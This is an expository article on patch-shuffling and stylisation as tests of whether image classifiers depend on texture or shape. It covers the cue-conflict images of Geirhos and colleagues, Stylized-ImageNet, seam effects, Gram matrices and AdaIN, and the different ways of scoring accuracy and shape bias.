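# Patch-shuffling and stylisation as tests of whether a vision model depends on texture or shape

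## Shape, texture and the two distortions

Patch-shuffling and stylisation are two ways of distorting photographs to find out what visual information an image classifier depends on. An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "tabby cat" or "airliner". Patch-shuffling cuts the picture into square tiles and rearranges them at random, which breaks up the object's shape but keeps the detail inside each tile. Stylisation repaints the picture with the colours and surface pattern of another image, often a painting, and leaves the main contours roughly where they were. Researchers compare a trained classifier's accuracy on the distorted pictures with its accuracy on the originals.

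Ordinary test accuracy does not show whether a classifier depends on shape or texture. A classifier that labels a photograph of a cat correctly may have used the cat's outline or its fur. Each of these is a cue, meaning a property of the image that can indicate the class, and in a normal photograph both indicate "cat". A classifier that used only outlines would therefore give the same answer as one that used only fur. Testing on more photographs of the same kind does not help much, because nearly all of them contain both cues.

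*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional neural network (CNN, an image model built from small filters that slide across the whole picture). The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Given an ordinary photograph of a cat, it put 71.1% of its confidence on "tabby cat". When the researchers replaced the cat's texture with elephant skin, a person could still see a cat, but the network put 63.9% on "Indian elephant", and its next two guesses were a lemur and a swan.

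That picture sets two cues against each other. The other approach is to remove one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue for removal because a cue can win a conflict merely by being conspicuous, while a cue that loses may still matter a great deal in normal pictures. But the results of removal can be ambiguous. If accuracy holds up, the classifier can do without the cue but may still use it when it is present. If accuracy collapses, the classifier may have needed the cue, the distortion may have damaged something else, or the picture may look too strange. Geirhos and colleagues raise this last possibility about their own silhouettes and edge drawings, since CNNs tend to cope badly with images unlike the ones they trained on.

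### What counts as texture and what counts as shape

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that the local statistics are about the same everywhere in the region. Two small windows on a patch of fur, for example, contain different hairs but look much alike. Grass and elephant skin also fit the definition, and so do many copies of one object. A single bottle does not have uniform statistics, since its neck looks different from its base, but a picture full of bottles side by side does. Several of the "texture" images in their experiments, particularly for man-made classes, showed repeated objects like this.

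Geirhos and colleagues use "object shape" for all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, which is broader than its silhouette. For the two distortions, it helps to split this into global and local shape. Global shape is the overall outline and the spatial arrangement of the parts, such as a cat's head at one end, its tail at the other and four legs below. Local shape covers the contours and part-level forms that fit inside a small region, such as an eye or a wheel rim.

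The definitions differ on local shape. In the picture full of bottles, every bottle has a neck and a shoulder with clear contours. A classifier that answers "bottle" may be responding to these repeated local shapes, which count as texture under the stationarity definition. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail, and they count part-level forms as shape. The same behaviour can therefore count as reliance on texture under one definition and on shape under the other, which explains part of the later dispute over texture bias. Colour is a separate cue from both texture and shape.

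### Patch-shuffling

The procedure takes four steps:

1. Resize or crop the image to a fixed size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Cut it into a grid of k × k equal square tiles that do not overlap.
3. Draw a random ordering of the k² tiles.
4. Fill the grid with the tiles in that order, without turning or resizing them, and give the result to the classifier.

A larger grid size k distorts the image more severely and removes more information. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used k = 2, 4 and 8, which became common choices. On a 224-pixel image, these give tiles 112, 56 and 28 pixels wide. Zhang and Zhu note that low-resolution images lose the most information, so they made no shuffled version of CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

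Randomly reordering the tiles disrupts a picture less when the grid is coarse. Each of the k² tiles has a 1 in k² chance of landing back in its own place, so on average one tile stays put whatever the value of k. At k = 2 that tile is a quarter of the picture. Four tiles have only 24 possible orders, one of which is the original, so a plain random reordering leaves about 4% of pictures unchanged. Neighbouring tiles also stay together more often on coarse grids. Any two tiles that touch have a 1 in 6 chance of remaining side by side in the same relation at k = 2, 1 in 20 at k = 4, and 1 in 72 at k = 8. A high score at k = 2 is therefore weak evidence of whether a model depends on texture or shape, especially since a 112-pixel tile can easily hold a whole face.

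Normally the network trains on intact photographs and is tested on shuffled ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) shuffled the training pictures as well, applying one fixed rearrangement to every training and test picture in CIFAR-10 and training a CNN from scratch on the result. Accuracy was 57.3% when all the individual pixels were rearranged, against 88.9% on natural images, and even rearranging a 4 × 4 grid of tiles lowered it considerably. This experiment measures how well a CNN can learn from consistently scrambled pictures, not which cues a normally trained network uses.

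Burgert and colleagues measured how cleanly shuffling separates shape from texture, using 800 ImageNet pictures and a 6 × 6 grid. Two measures of fine detail, local variance and high-frequency energy, stayed at 1.000 of their original value. Two measures of whether edges and brightness gradients were still in the right places fell to 0.205 and 0.147. Shuffling therefore keeps texture and disrupts shape, roughly as intended. However, the scale runs from 0 to 1, so it does not register the detail that shuffling adds to some extent.

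### The seams between tiles

Shuffling a picture's tiles creates straight edges where newly adjacent tiles meet, and cuts off contours that used to cross the tile boundaries. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, a study of human visual cortex, describes the same problem in brain imaging, where scrambling on a grid adds straight edges and also shortens and redistributes the existing ones. A brain or a network may then respond differently to a scrambled picture for reasons that have nothing to do with recognising an object.

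The receptive field of a unit in a network is the region of the input image that can influence it. A classifier whose units all have receptive fields of 33 × 33 pixels can score each such window for evidence of each class, average the scores over the whole image, and pick the class with the highest average. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built classifiers of this type, with windows 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Global shape cannot influence such a model, because the average does not depend on where the windows were. Patch-shuffling can still change its accuracy, because windows that cross the seams between shuffled patches contain combinations of pixels that were not in the original image.

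It would not, because many of the windows straddle a seam. At k = 2 the tiles are 112 pixels wide, and a 33-pixel window fits inside a tile in 112 − 32 = 80 positions along each side. With one window for every pixel of the image, the fraction that avoid the seams is therefore (80/112)², or about 51%. At k = 4 it is (24/56)², or about 18%. At k = 8 the tiles are only 28 pixels wide, so no window fits inside one. The table gives the same calculation for all three window widths.

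| Window width | k = 2 (112-pixel tiles) | k = 4 (56-pixel tiles) | k = 8 (28-pixel tiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 17 pixels | 73% | 51% | 18% |
| 33 pixels | 51% | 18% | 0% |

These figures count a window that runs off the edge of the picture as cut. If we count only windows wholly inside the picture, the figures for 33-pixel windows rise to 69% at k = 2 and 25% at k = 4, and remain zero at k = 8.

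A window that spans a cut between patches contains a combination of fragments that probably never appeared in the classifier's training data, so its evidence is unreliable. Even a purely local model therefore loses accuracy on fine grids, and a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that a network was using global shape. Brendel and Bethge note more generally that overlapping receptive fields make it hard to scramble an image without changing the counts of its local features.

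In *Random Mask*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) shuffled 5,000 ImageNet pictures that two networks had both classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. One of them, an ordinary ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50), still classified 99.58% of the pictures correctly at k = 2 and 82.66% at k = 4, but only 17.56% at k = 8. At k = 4, with the picture in sixteen pieces, the network hardly needed the overall layout, at least for pictures this easy. The drop at k = 8 is much harder to interpret. It could mean that the network relies on layout after all, that it relies on local shapes too big to fit in a 28-pixel tile, or that the seams themselves cause errors.

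Burgert and colleagues pair shuffling with patch rotation, which turns each tile in place, breaking edges but keeping the rough layout. Vision transformers also cut their input into square patches, which raises the separate question of whether the test's grid lines up with the model's. No variant of the method removes every kind of shape. Fan and Zeng (2022), in *Abutting Grating Illusion*, point out that shuffling destroys global shape but leaves local shape in place, and that of the stimuli they review, only full-frame patches of texture contain no shape at all.

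### Stylisation

Stylisation uses style transfer, a family of algorithms that render one image (the content image) in the style of another (the style image). The two algorithms that matter for these tests both measure content and style using a CNN already trained to recognise objects, usually VGG-19. Each filter in each layer of the network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly that filter responded at each position in the image. The algorithms take content from the feature maps themselves and style from statistics computed over them.

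Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, supplied the statistic. Write F_ip for the response of filter i at position p in some layer. The Gram matrix of that layer has one entry for every pair of filters:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip} F_{jp}$$

An entry of the Gram matrix is large when filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix does not record where those places are. If filter 1 responds 2, 0, 1 at three positions and filter 2 responds 1, 3, 0, the entry for the pair is 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×0 = 2. Reordering the positions changes the order of the three products but not their sum. The Gram matrix therefore does not depend on the spatial arrangement that patch-shuffling scrambles. This suits a model of texture because textures are stationary by definition, so a description of one should not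 depend on position.

To make a new sample of a texture, the algorithm starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels until the new image's Gram matrices match the original's in several layers. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses essentially this method, and reports that the results keep the original's visible texture but lose its spatial structure. If the original is a photograph of an object, the output is a jumble of recognisable pieces. Matching more layers makes the pieces larger, because units in higher layers have larger receptive fields.

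Gram matrices carry a lot of information about objects. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices from the last pooling layer of VGG-19. The correct class was among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, against 88.6% for the full network. Texture synthesis can also scramble an image without cutting it into tiles. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs this way, the accuracy of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. This is good evidence that VGG-16 needs little global shape, but the method builds its images to reproduce the feature statistics of a VGG network, so they should disturb a VGG network least. Brendel and Bethge add that the synthesis does not work for the ResNet and DenseNet families.

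Style transfer adds a second requirement. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge again start from noise, but now minimise a weighted sum of two errors. The content error is the squared difference between the new image's feature maps and the photograph's in one fairly high layer. The style error is the squared difference between the new image's Gram matrices and the painting's, over five layers from low to high. The content term preserves layout, because feature maps record position, while the style term reproduces the painting's colours and small-scale structure. Putting more weight on content keeps the photograph recognisable but weakens the match to the painting. Putting more weight on style gives a texturised painting with hardly any of the photograph left in it. Gatys and colleagues say that content and style cannot be fully disentangled, and that usually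 no image satisfies both requirements perfectly.

The drawback is speed, since every output needs its own optimisation. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the optimisation with a single pass through a network. Their method, AdaIN, encodes both images with the first few layers of VGG-19 and then adjusts the content image's feature maps x to the style image's feature maps y, one filter at a time:

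$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \mu_y + \frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,(x - \mu_x)$$

Here μ_x and σ_x are the mean and standard deviation of a filter's responses over all positions in the photograph, and μ_y and σ_y are the same statistics for the painting. Subtracting μ_x and dividing by σ_x removes the photograph's mean and spread from the map, and multiplying by σ_y and adding μ_y replaces them with the painting's. Suppose a filter responds 1 at one position in the photograph and 3 at another, so that the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the same filter has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the painting, the two responses become 6 and 14. The filter still responds more strongly at the second position, so the layout survives. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings.

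A blending coefficient, α, sets the strength of the effect. With f for the encoder, g for the decoder, c for the content image and s for the style image, the output is

$$T(c, s, \alpha) = g\big((1 - \alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s))\big)$$

At α = 0 the network approximately reproduces the photograph, and at α = 1 it applies the style fully. Geirhos and colleagues used α = 1 to build Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each picture takes the style of a randomly chosen painting. They kept the slower optimisation method for their cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, so that their results would not depend on a single stylisation technique.

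The two methods suited different jobs because they ran at very different speeds. On 256-pixel images, Huang and Belongie timed the optimisation method at about 14 seconds per image and AdaIN at 0.027 seconds, including the time to encode the style. At those speeds, a single graphics card would need about 210 days to stylise ImageNet's 1.28 million training images by optimisation, and about ten hours with AdaIN. AdaIN describes style more crudely, however, because it matches only the mean and spread of each filter's responses and leaves out the correlations between filters that a Gram matrix records.

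Stylisation changes colour as well as texture, unless the user first matches the painting's colours to the photograph's, an option Huang and Belongie offer. The colour change alone probably explains little of the drop in recognition, since the CNNs that Geirhos and colleagues tested recognised greyscale objects as accurately as coloured ones, although wrong colours are a harsher test than no colour. Full-strength stylisation usually preserves a cat's outline, but brushstrokes may hide its eyes and whiskers, and the painting adds edges of its own. Zhang and Zhu, who used both distortions, accept that texture and shape cannot be perfectly separated.

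A classifier that relies on texture should do well on coarsely shuffled pictures and badly on stylised ones. So should a classifier that relies on local shape, since details such as eyes and wheel rims stay intact in large tiles but disappear when the picture is stylised. Together, the two tests separate global shape from everything else fairly well, but they are much worse at telling texture from local shape.

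### From jumbled pictures to tests of networks

Researchers used shuffled pictures long before neural networks could classify photographs. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Biederman showed that people recognise objects less well in a randomly jumbled scene than in a coherent one. Brain-imaging researchers later used grid-scrambled pictures as a control to locate the lateral occipital complex, a part of human visual cortex that responds to objects. *A problem of overlap* describes comparing intact with scrambled objects as the standard way to find this region, which hundreds of imaging studies have measured.

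Computer vision researchers took up the method to compare people with machines. In *Recognizing Jumbled Images*, Parikh (2011) asked online workers to name the scene or object in pictures cut into an n × n grid of blocks and shuffled. With eight kinds of outdoor scene to choose from and no time limit, people held up well on grids up to 12 × 12, or blocks about 21 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image. Parikh also had people classify single blocks on their own. Their individual answers were poor, but a simple majority vote over the blocks predicted quite well what people said about the whole jumbled picture. A basic machine version of the same vote matched human accuracy on jumbled pictures. Parikh concluded that machines already used local information about as well as people did, and that the gap on intact pictures must come from global information. Parikh stresses that the tolerable grid size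 depends heavily on the task, because tiny pieces are enough to tell a forest from a sunset but not one make of car from another.

Three years later Borji and Itti, in *Human vs. computer in scene and object recognition*, included Parikh's jumbled pictures, on a 6 × 6 grid, in a battery of tests for 14 vision models that relied on hand-designed features. Tests of deep networks followed. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, used displays that kept an object's local features but disrupted its global shape. They concluded that the networks had access to some local shape but not to global shape. Zhang and Zhu, and Luo and colleagues, used the plain k × k shuffle on photographs. *The Shape of Events* (2026) calls patch-shuffling a widely adopted diagnostic.

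Stylisation became a test of texture and shape dependence more directly than patch-shuffling did. In 2015, Gatys and colleagues suggested that their algorithm could produce new stimuli for studying perception, with content and appearance varied independently. Three years later, Geirhos and colleagues made such stimuli and showed the same stylised pictures to people and networks.

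## How accuracy on distorted images is scored

Researchers test each network on the original ("clean") pictures and on distorted copies. They can turn the answers into a single score in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two networks appears to depend more on shape. Suppose network A correctly classifies 90% of the clean pictures and 45% of the shuffled ones, while network B correctly classifies 70% and 40%.

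### Raw accuracy, the gap and relative accuracy

Raw accuracy is the fraction of distorted pictures that a network labels correctly:

$$A_{\text{dist}} = \frac{\text{distorted pictures labelled correctly}}{\text{all distorted pictures}}$$

Network A leads on this score, by 45% to 40%. But A was also much better on clean pictures, and raw accuracy leaves that out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, therefore report a second number, the gap between clean and distorted accuracy:

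$$\text{Gap} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{dist}}$$

A's gap is 45 percentage points and B's is 30, so B now does better. The two scores also give different results on real data. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, most of the vision transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested were more accurate than the CNNs, but the two groups' gaps were about the same size, so much of the transformers' lead on renditions already existed on photographs.

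The gap favours weak networks, which have less accuracy to lose. Suppose an equally invented network C falls from 40% to 15%. Its gap of 25 points is the smallest of the three, although it has lost more than half of its correct answers. Relative accuracy, the main score that Burgert and colleagues use to compare people with networks, avoids this by dividing:

$$\text{Relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{dist}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

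This gives 50% for A, 57% for B and 37.5% for C. It doesn't reflect absolute accuracy, so a network whose accuracy fell from 7% to 4% would get the same 57% as B.

A has higher raw accuracy than B but does worse on the other two scores, and both orderings are correct. A is the better choice for labelling shuffled pictures because it will get more of them right. The losses are the better measure of how much a network's normal performance depends on intact layout, and A loses half of its accuracy while B loses 43%. A's higher raw accuracy may come from better training that has nothing to do with layout.

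### Correcting for chance

With K equally common classes, a network that guesses at random is right 1/K of the time, which is 5% for 20 classes and 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), which tested classifiers on small sections of agricultural photographs, compares the results on each dataset with that dataset's 1/K rather than with a single threshold.

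Relative accuracy ignores chance, which matters when there are few classes. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RetinaMNIST, a set of eye photographs in five classes, and it reached 57.5%. If a distortion reduced this network to guessing, it would score 20%, and its relative accuracy would still be 35%. On ImageNet the same collapse would give a relative accuracy close to zero. To compare datasets, Burgert and colleagues therefore rescale the score:

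$$\text{Rescaled accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{dist}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A network that guesses now scores 0, and one that matches its clean accuracy scores 1. Burgert and colleagues call this "relative accuracy" too, so a reader has to check which formula produced a given figure. If the invented networks were choosing among 20 classes, A would score 40/85, or 47%, and B would score 35/65, or 54%.

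Like relative accuracy, rescaled accuracy doesn't show the absolute level, and calculating it requires the correct value for chance. If one of the K classes is much more common than the others, a network that always predicts that class scores above 1/K without recognising anything, unless researchers average the accuracies of the individual classes. When an image can have several correct labels, chance is not simply 1/K, so Burgert and colleagues estimated it by simulating random predictions.

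### Which pictures and answers count

All of these scores use every test picture. Zhang and Zhu instead start from the pictures that a network classified correctly when they were clean, and ask how many of those it still gets right:

$$A_{\text{own}} = \frac{\text{pictures correct in both versions}}{\text{pictures correct when clean}}$$

Relative accuracy is similar, but it also credits pictures that the network gets right only after the distortion, so it is never lower than A_own. The difference can be large for weak networks. The totals for the invented network B are compatible with any A_own from 14% to 57%. At 14%, B would get only 10% of pictures right in both versions, and it would also get right, after shuffling, all of the 30% that it misclassified when clean. That is very unlikely, but the totals alone cannot rule it out.

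A_own also has the drawback that each network is scored on its own set of pictures. A weaker network's set is smaller and probably easier. On stylised pictures from Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, Zhang and Zhu's standard network had an A_own of 16.83% and a clean accuracy of 83.32%. A network that had undergone strong adversarial training, meaning training on deliberately perturbed pictures, had an A_own of 19.75% and a clean accuracy of 66.41%. The product of the two figures is the share of all test pictures that a network got right in both versions. It is 14.0% for the standard network and 13.1% for the adversarially trained one, so the order reverses. This happens for only two of Zhang and Zhu's nine adversarially trained networks, and for none on their other stylised dataset, so their general finding does not depend on the choice of score. They also guarded against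 the problem by including an underfitted network, which is an ordinary network with similarly low clean accuracy.

Researchers can give every network the same test by keeping only the pictures that all of them classify correctly when clean:

$$A_{\text{common}} = \frac{\text{shared pictures correct when distorted}}{\text{pictures that every network gets right when clean}}$$

*Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) compared five networks this way on 20 ImageNet classes. Each network classified about 87% of the 1,000 clean pictures correctly, but only 644 pictures were classified correctly by all five. The shared set depends on which networks are compared, so adding a weak one changes every network's score. It also leaves out hard pictures, which tends to raise the scores. At k = 4, the network trained only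 on ordinary photographs scored 41.9% on the shared pictures and 36.0% on all 1,000.

The five networks ranked in the same order on the shared pictures as on the full set at k = 2, 4 and 8, so the filter did not change the conclusions. But the networks had nearly equal clean accuracy, which is when the choice of score matters least. Luo and colleagues' 99% confidence threshold is a much stricter filter of the same kind.

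Scores also depend on the rule for counting an answer as correct. In their comparison with people, Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if the network put more than half of its total confidence on the right category. Shuffling lowers confidence, so this rule rejects some correct top guesses. When they accepted the top guess regardless of confidence, a standard ResNet-50's score on a 6 × 6 grid rose from 27.6% to 36.1%. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, rose from 64.7% to 74.8%. The differences between networks stayed much the same, but scores from the two rules are not directly comparable.

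### Shape bias

Shape bias applies only to cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another and so have two labels that could count as right. It is the fraction of shape answers among the answers that match either label:

$$\text{Shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape label nor the texture label, so it does not measure how often the network recognised either one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias, 80%, as one with 80% and 20%.

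Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) note in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the ratio rises when a network gets better at shape and also when it gets worse at texture. Mummadi and colleagues trained one network on ordinary photographs and stylised pictures, and another on ordinary photographs and edge maps, which are outline drawings extracted from photographs. On 100 cue-conflict images, the network trained on stylised pictures gave 32 shape answers and 2 texture answers, for a shape bias of 94%. The network trained on edge maps gave 46 and 15, for a shape bias of 75%. The edge-map network recognised more shapes, but its shape bias was lower because it also recognised more textures.

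Shape bias also depends on which answers the network may give. Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images cover 16 broad categories, and the usual procedure ignores a network's confidence in anything else. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on CNNs trained on ImageNet. When every label was allowed, the networks' top answer matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%, on average. When only the 16 categories were allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with every label allowed and 40% with only the 16 categories, for the same networks and images.

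Researchers also summarise the ratio in different ways. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the per-category values. A median keeps one odd category from dominating the result, but it gives a category with only three matching answers the same weight as one with sixty.

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each cue separately. They rank all of the network's labels by confidence, find the rank r of the correct label for each image, and average the reciprocals:

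$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label ranked second scores 1/2, and one ranked hundredth scores 1/100. Computing this score separately for shape and texture shows whether a network is good at both, which the ratio cannot show.

### Reading the two distortions together

Results on shuffled and stylised pictures together narrow the possible explanations more than either set does alone. In the table, a network "keeps" its accuracy if, after correcting for chance, it retains most of its accuracy on undistorted pictures.

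| | Keeps accuracy on stylised pictures | Loses accuracy on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps accuracy on shuffled pictures | Either cue is enough without the other; or both distortions were too mild; or the network trained on similar distortions | Reliance on texture; or on local shape that fits inside a tile but disappears under brushstrokes; or on colour; or fragility to stylised pictures in particular |
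| Loses accuracy on shuffled pictures | Reliance on global shape, or on contours longer than a tile; or fragility to the seams between tiles; or training on stylised pictures | A need for texture and shape together; or distortions so harsh that little information remained; or fragility to unfamiliar pictures of any kind |

Fragility appears in three of the four cells, and accuracy scores alone cannot rule it out. An experiment by Mummadi and colleagues helps show how large its effect might be. They took a ResNet-18 that had trained only on ordinary photographs and scored 42.0% on stylised ones. They then retrained it on stylised pictures, keeping its filters fixed and changing only the scale and shift that its normalisation layers apply to each feature map. AdaIN alters the same kind of quantities when it stylises a picture. Accuracy rose to 68.0%, and the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict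 images rose from 63 to 130.

The filters were therefore already picking up a good deal of usable shape information, and much of the original loss came from how the network scaled their responses. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary CNNs learn shape features but give them little weight. An equally good explanation is that the new scales and shifts may only compensate for feature statistics the network had never encountered, in which case the low score mostly reflected fragility. Either way, a score of 42.0% on stylised pictures does not show that the network had failed to learn shape.

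The strength of each distortion also affects which cell a network falls into. If a network loses more accuracy under full stylisation than under a 2 × 2 shuffle, the stylisation may simply be the harsher distortion. Comparing several networks on the same distortion is safer, as long as the distortion leaves enough information for their scores to differ. Zhang and Zhu found that all the networks they tested scored about the same at k = 8, which they attribute largely to severe loss of information.

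### Sufficiency, dependence and preference

Researchers use these scores to support three different claims about a cue.

A cue is sufficient if the network can classify pictures from that cue alone. The evidence for this is raw accuracy well above chance on pictures that contain little else. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, for example, classify pictures using only small windows. According to Doshi and colleagues, the version with 9 × 9 pixel windows classifies 41.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the 33-pixel version 61.3%. Small patches of a photograph are therefore enough to identify many objects, but an ordinary ResNet-50 can combine information from the whole picture and may not classify objects in the same way.

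A network depends on a cue if its accuracy falls when the cue is missing and everything else is intact. The gap, relative accuracy and rescaled accuracy all give evidence about this dependence, although accuracy may also fall because of the seams between tiles or because the images are unfamiliar. In the invented example, A's higher raw accuracy is evidence that the detail inside the tiles is enough for it to recognise more pictures, but its larger loss suggests that it depends more on how the tiles are arranged.

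Shape bias measures only which cue a network prefers, meaning the one its answers follow when shape and texture conflict. A network that can recognise any animal from either its outline or its skin or fur depends on neither cue, because it can always use the other. Given a cat with elephant skin, it still has to give one answer. If it always answers with the texture, its shape bias is 0%, even though it could name every animal from a silhouette.

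## Cue-conflict images and Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues created the cue-conflict images and Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) for a 2018 paper, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2019. They compared four CNNs with people on the cue-conflict images, then trained CNNs on SIN to see whether this would remove their preference for texture. The four networks were AlexNet (2012), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (both 2014) and ResNet-50 (2015). Stronger networks have since replaced all four, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the images are still widely used. Burgert and colleagues, who dispute the paper's conclusion, call its protocol a de facto standard.

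The Stylized-ImageNet paper's findings were surprising at the time. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the older view that early layers of a CNN respond to edges and blobs, deeper layers combine these into complex object shapes, and the network recognises objects by those shapes.

### Why not just remove the texture?

The experiments started from 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. Five of the categories are animals (cat, dog, elephant, bird and bear), five are vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane), and the other six are household objects (chair, oven, clock, knife, bottle and keyboard). Broad categories let people take the test without learning ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. The researchers pooled each network's confidence in the ImageNet classes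 that belong to each category, so "tabby cat" counted towards "cat".

The first tests removed information from the images. One set kept only a black silhouette of each object, and another kept only the lines found by an automatic edge detector. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on the edge drawings. We would expect this if the networks needed texture, but they may also have failed because the images were unfamiliar. A silhouette, for example, has just two brightness values and no interior detail.

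Cue-conflict images help distinguish reliance on texture from confusion caused by unfamiliar images, because the wrong answers are informative too. If a strange picture merely confuses a network, its mistakes should be scattered over the 16 categories, and only about one answer in 16 should match the texture. If the network is following texture, it should repeatedly answer "elephant" for objects covered in elephant skin. The unfamiliar look of stylised pictures may still increase errors of all kinds, but it does not obviously explain why those errors would match the texture.

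### How the researchers made the 1,280 images

Each cue-conflict image combines one of 160 object photographs with one of 48 texture photographs (three per category). The researchers found most of the photographs with image searches such as "bottle white background" or "bottle texture". They kept only those that all four networks classified correctly and replaced the rest. So if a network did not answer "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin, the reason was not that it failed to recognise the skin in the original photograph.

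The 48 textures and 160 objects allow 7,680 combinations, too many for one person to view in a session. The researchers therefore made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, choosing the source photographs at random, for a total of 1,280. In sixteen of the pairings, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. These 80 images contain no conflict, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis of shape bias and used the other 1,200.

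The cue-conflict images were made with the slower, optimisation-based style transfer of Gatys and colleagues, which uses the features of a CNN trained on ImageNet. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the test images are therefore not independent of the kind of network under test. Other critics object that the algorithm transfers more than texture, including colour and pieces of contour.

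### What the human observers did

The paper reports 48,560 trials by 97 observers, but these were spread over nine experiments, and nobody took part in more than one. Its main result for humans comes from the ten people who saw the cue-conflict images under neutral instructions.

A trial took 2.2 seconds:

1. A small square appeared in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds, to fix the observer's gaze.
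2. The picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, filling about three degrees of the visual field.
3. A pattern of random noise replaced it for 200 milliseconds, which limits how long the visual system can go on processing the picture.
4. A 4 × 4 grid of category icons appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and the observer clicked on one.

Geirhos and colleagues give the display time of each image as 300 milliseconds in their main text and 200 in the appendix. Only 200 fits the total of 2.2 seconds per image and the 47 minutes they report for a session of 1,280 images.

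Observers practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep and the correct answer after each mistake. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so this feedback could not have taught anyone to prefer one of them. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy in the experiments that had correct answers, but not in the cue-conflict ones. Burgert and colleagues suspect that the icons, which show outlines, nudged people towards shape.

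### People answered with the shape and networks with the texture

The first column of figures is the shape bias, and the second is the remaining share, which followed the texture.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks chose the texture more often than the shape, while people almost always chose the shape. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias in much deeper, wider and more compressed CNNs. It also appeared in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, so it was not specific to ImageNet.

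These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, since an algorithm had combined randomly chosen pictures and nobody had checked the results. Hermann and colleagues later reported that a ResNet-50 they had trained themselves matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. It still matched the texture almost eight times as often as random guessing would, which is strong evidence that texture was driving those answers. It matched the shape less than twice as often as guessing would.

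The human figure is harder to interpret. In one control experiment, ten new observers saw the same images but were told to ignore texture and report the shape, and their answers were almost identical to those given under neutral instructions. In another, ten observers were told to ignore shape and report the texture, and they still gave many shape answers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people use shape by default and find it very hard to disregard. But Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the observers who tried to report texture named the correct category only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so people could barely identify the texture category from these images. The 95.9% therefore partly reflects which cue people could recognise, and doesn't reliably show which they would choose if both were equally clear.

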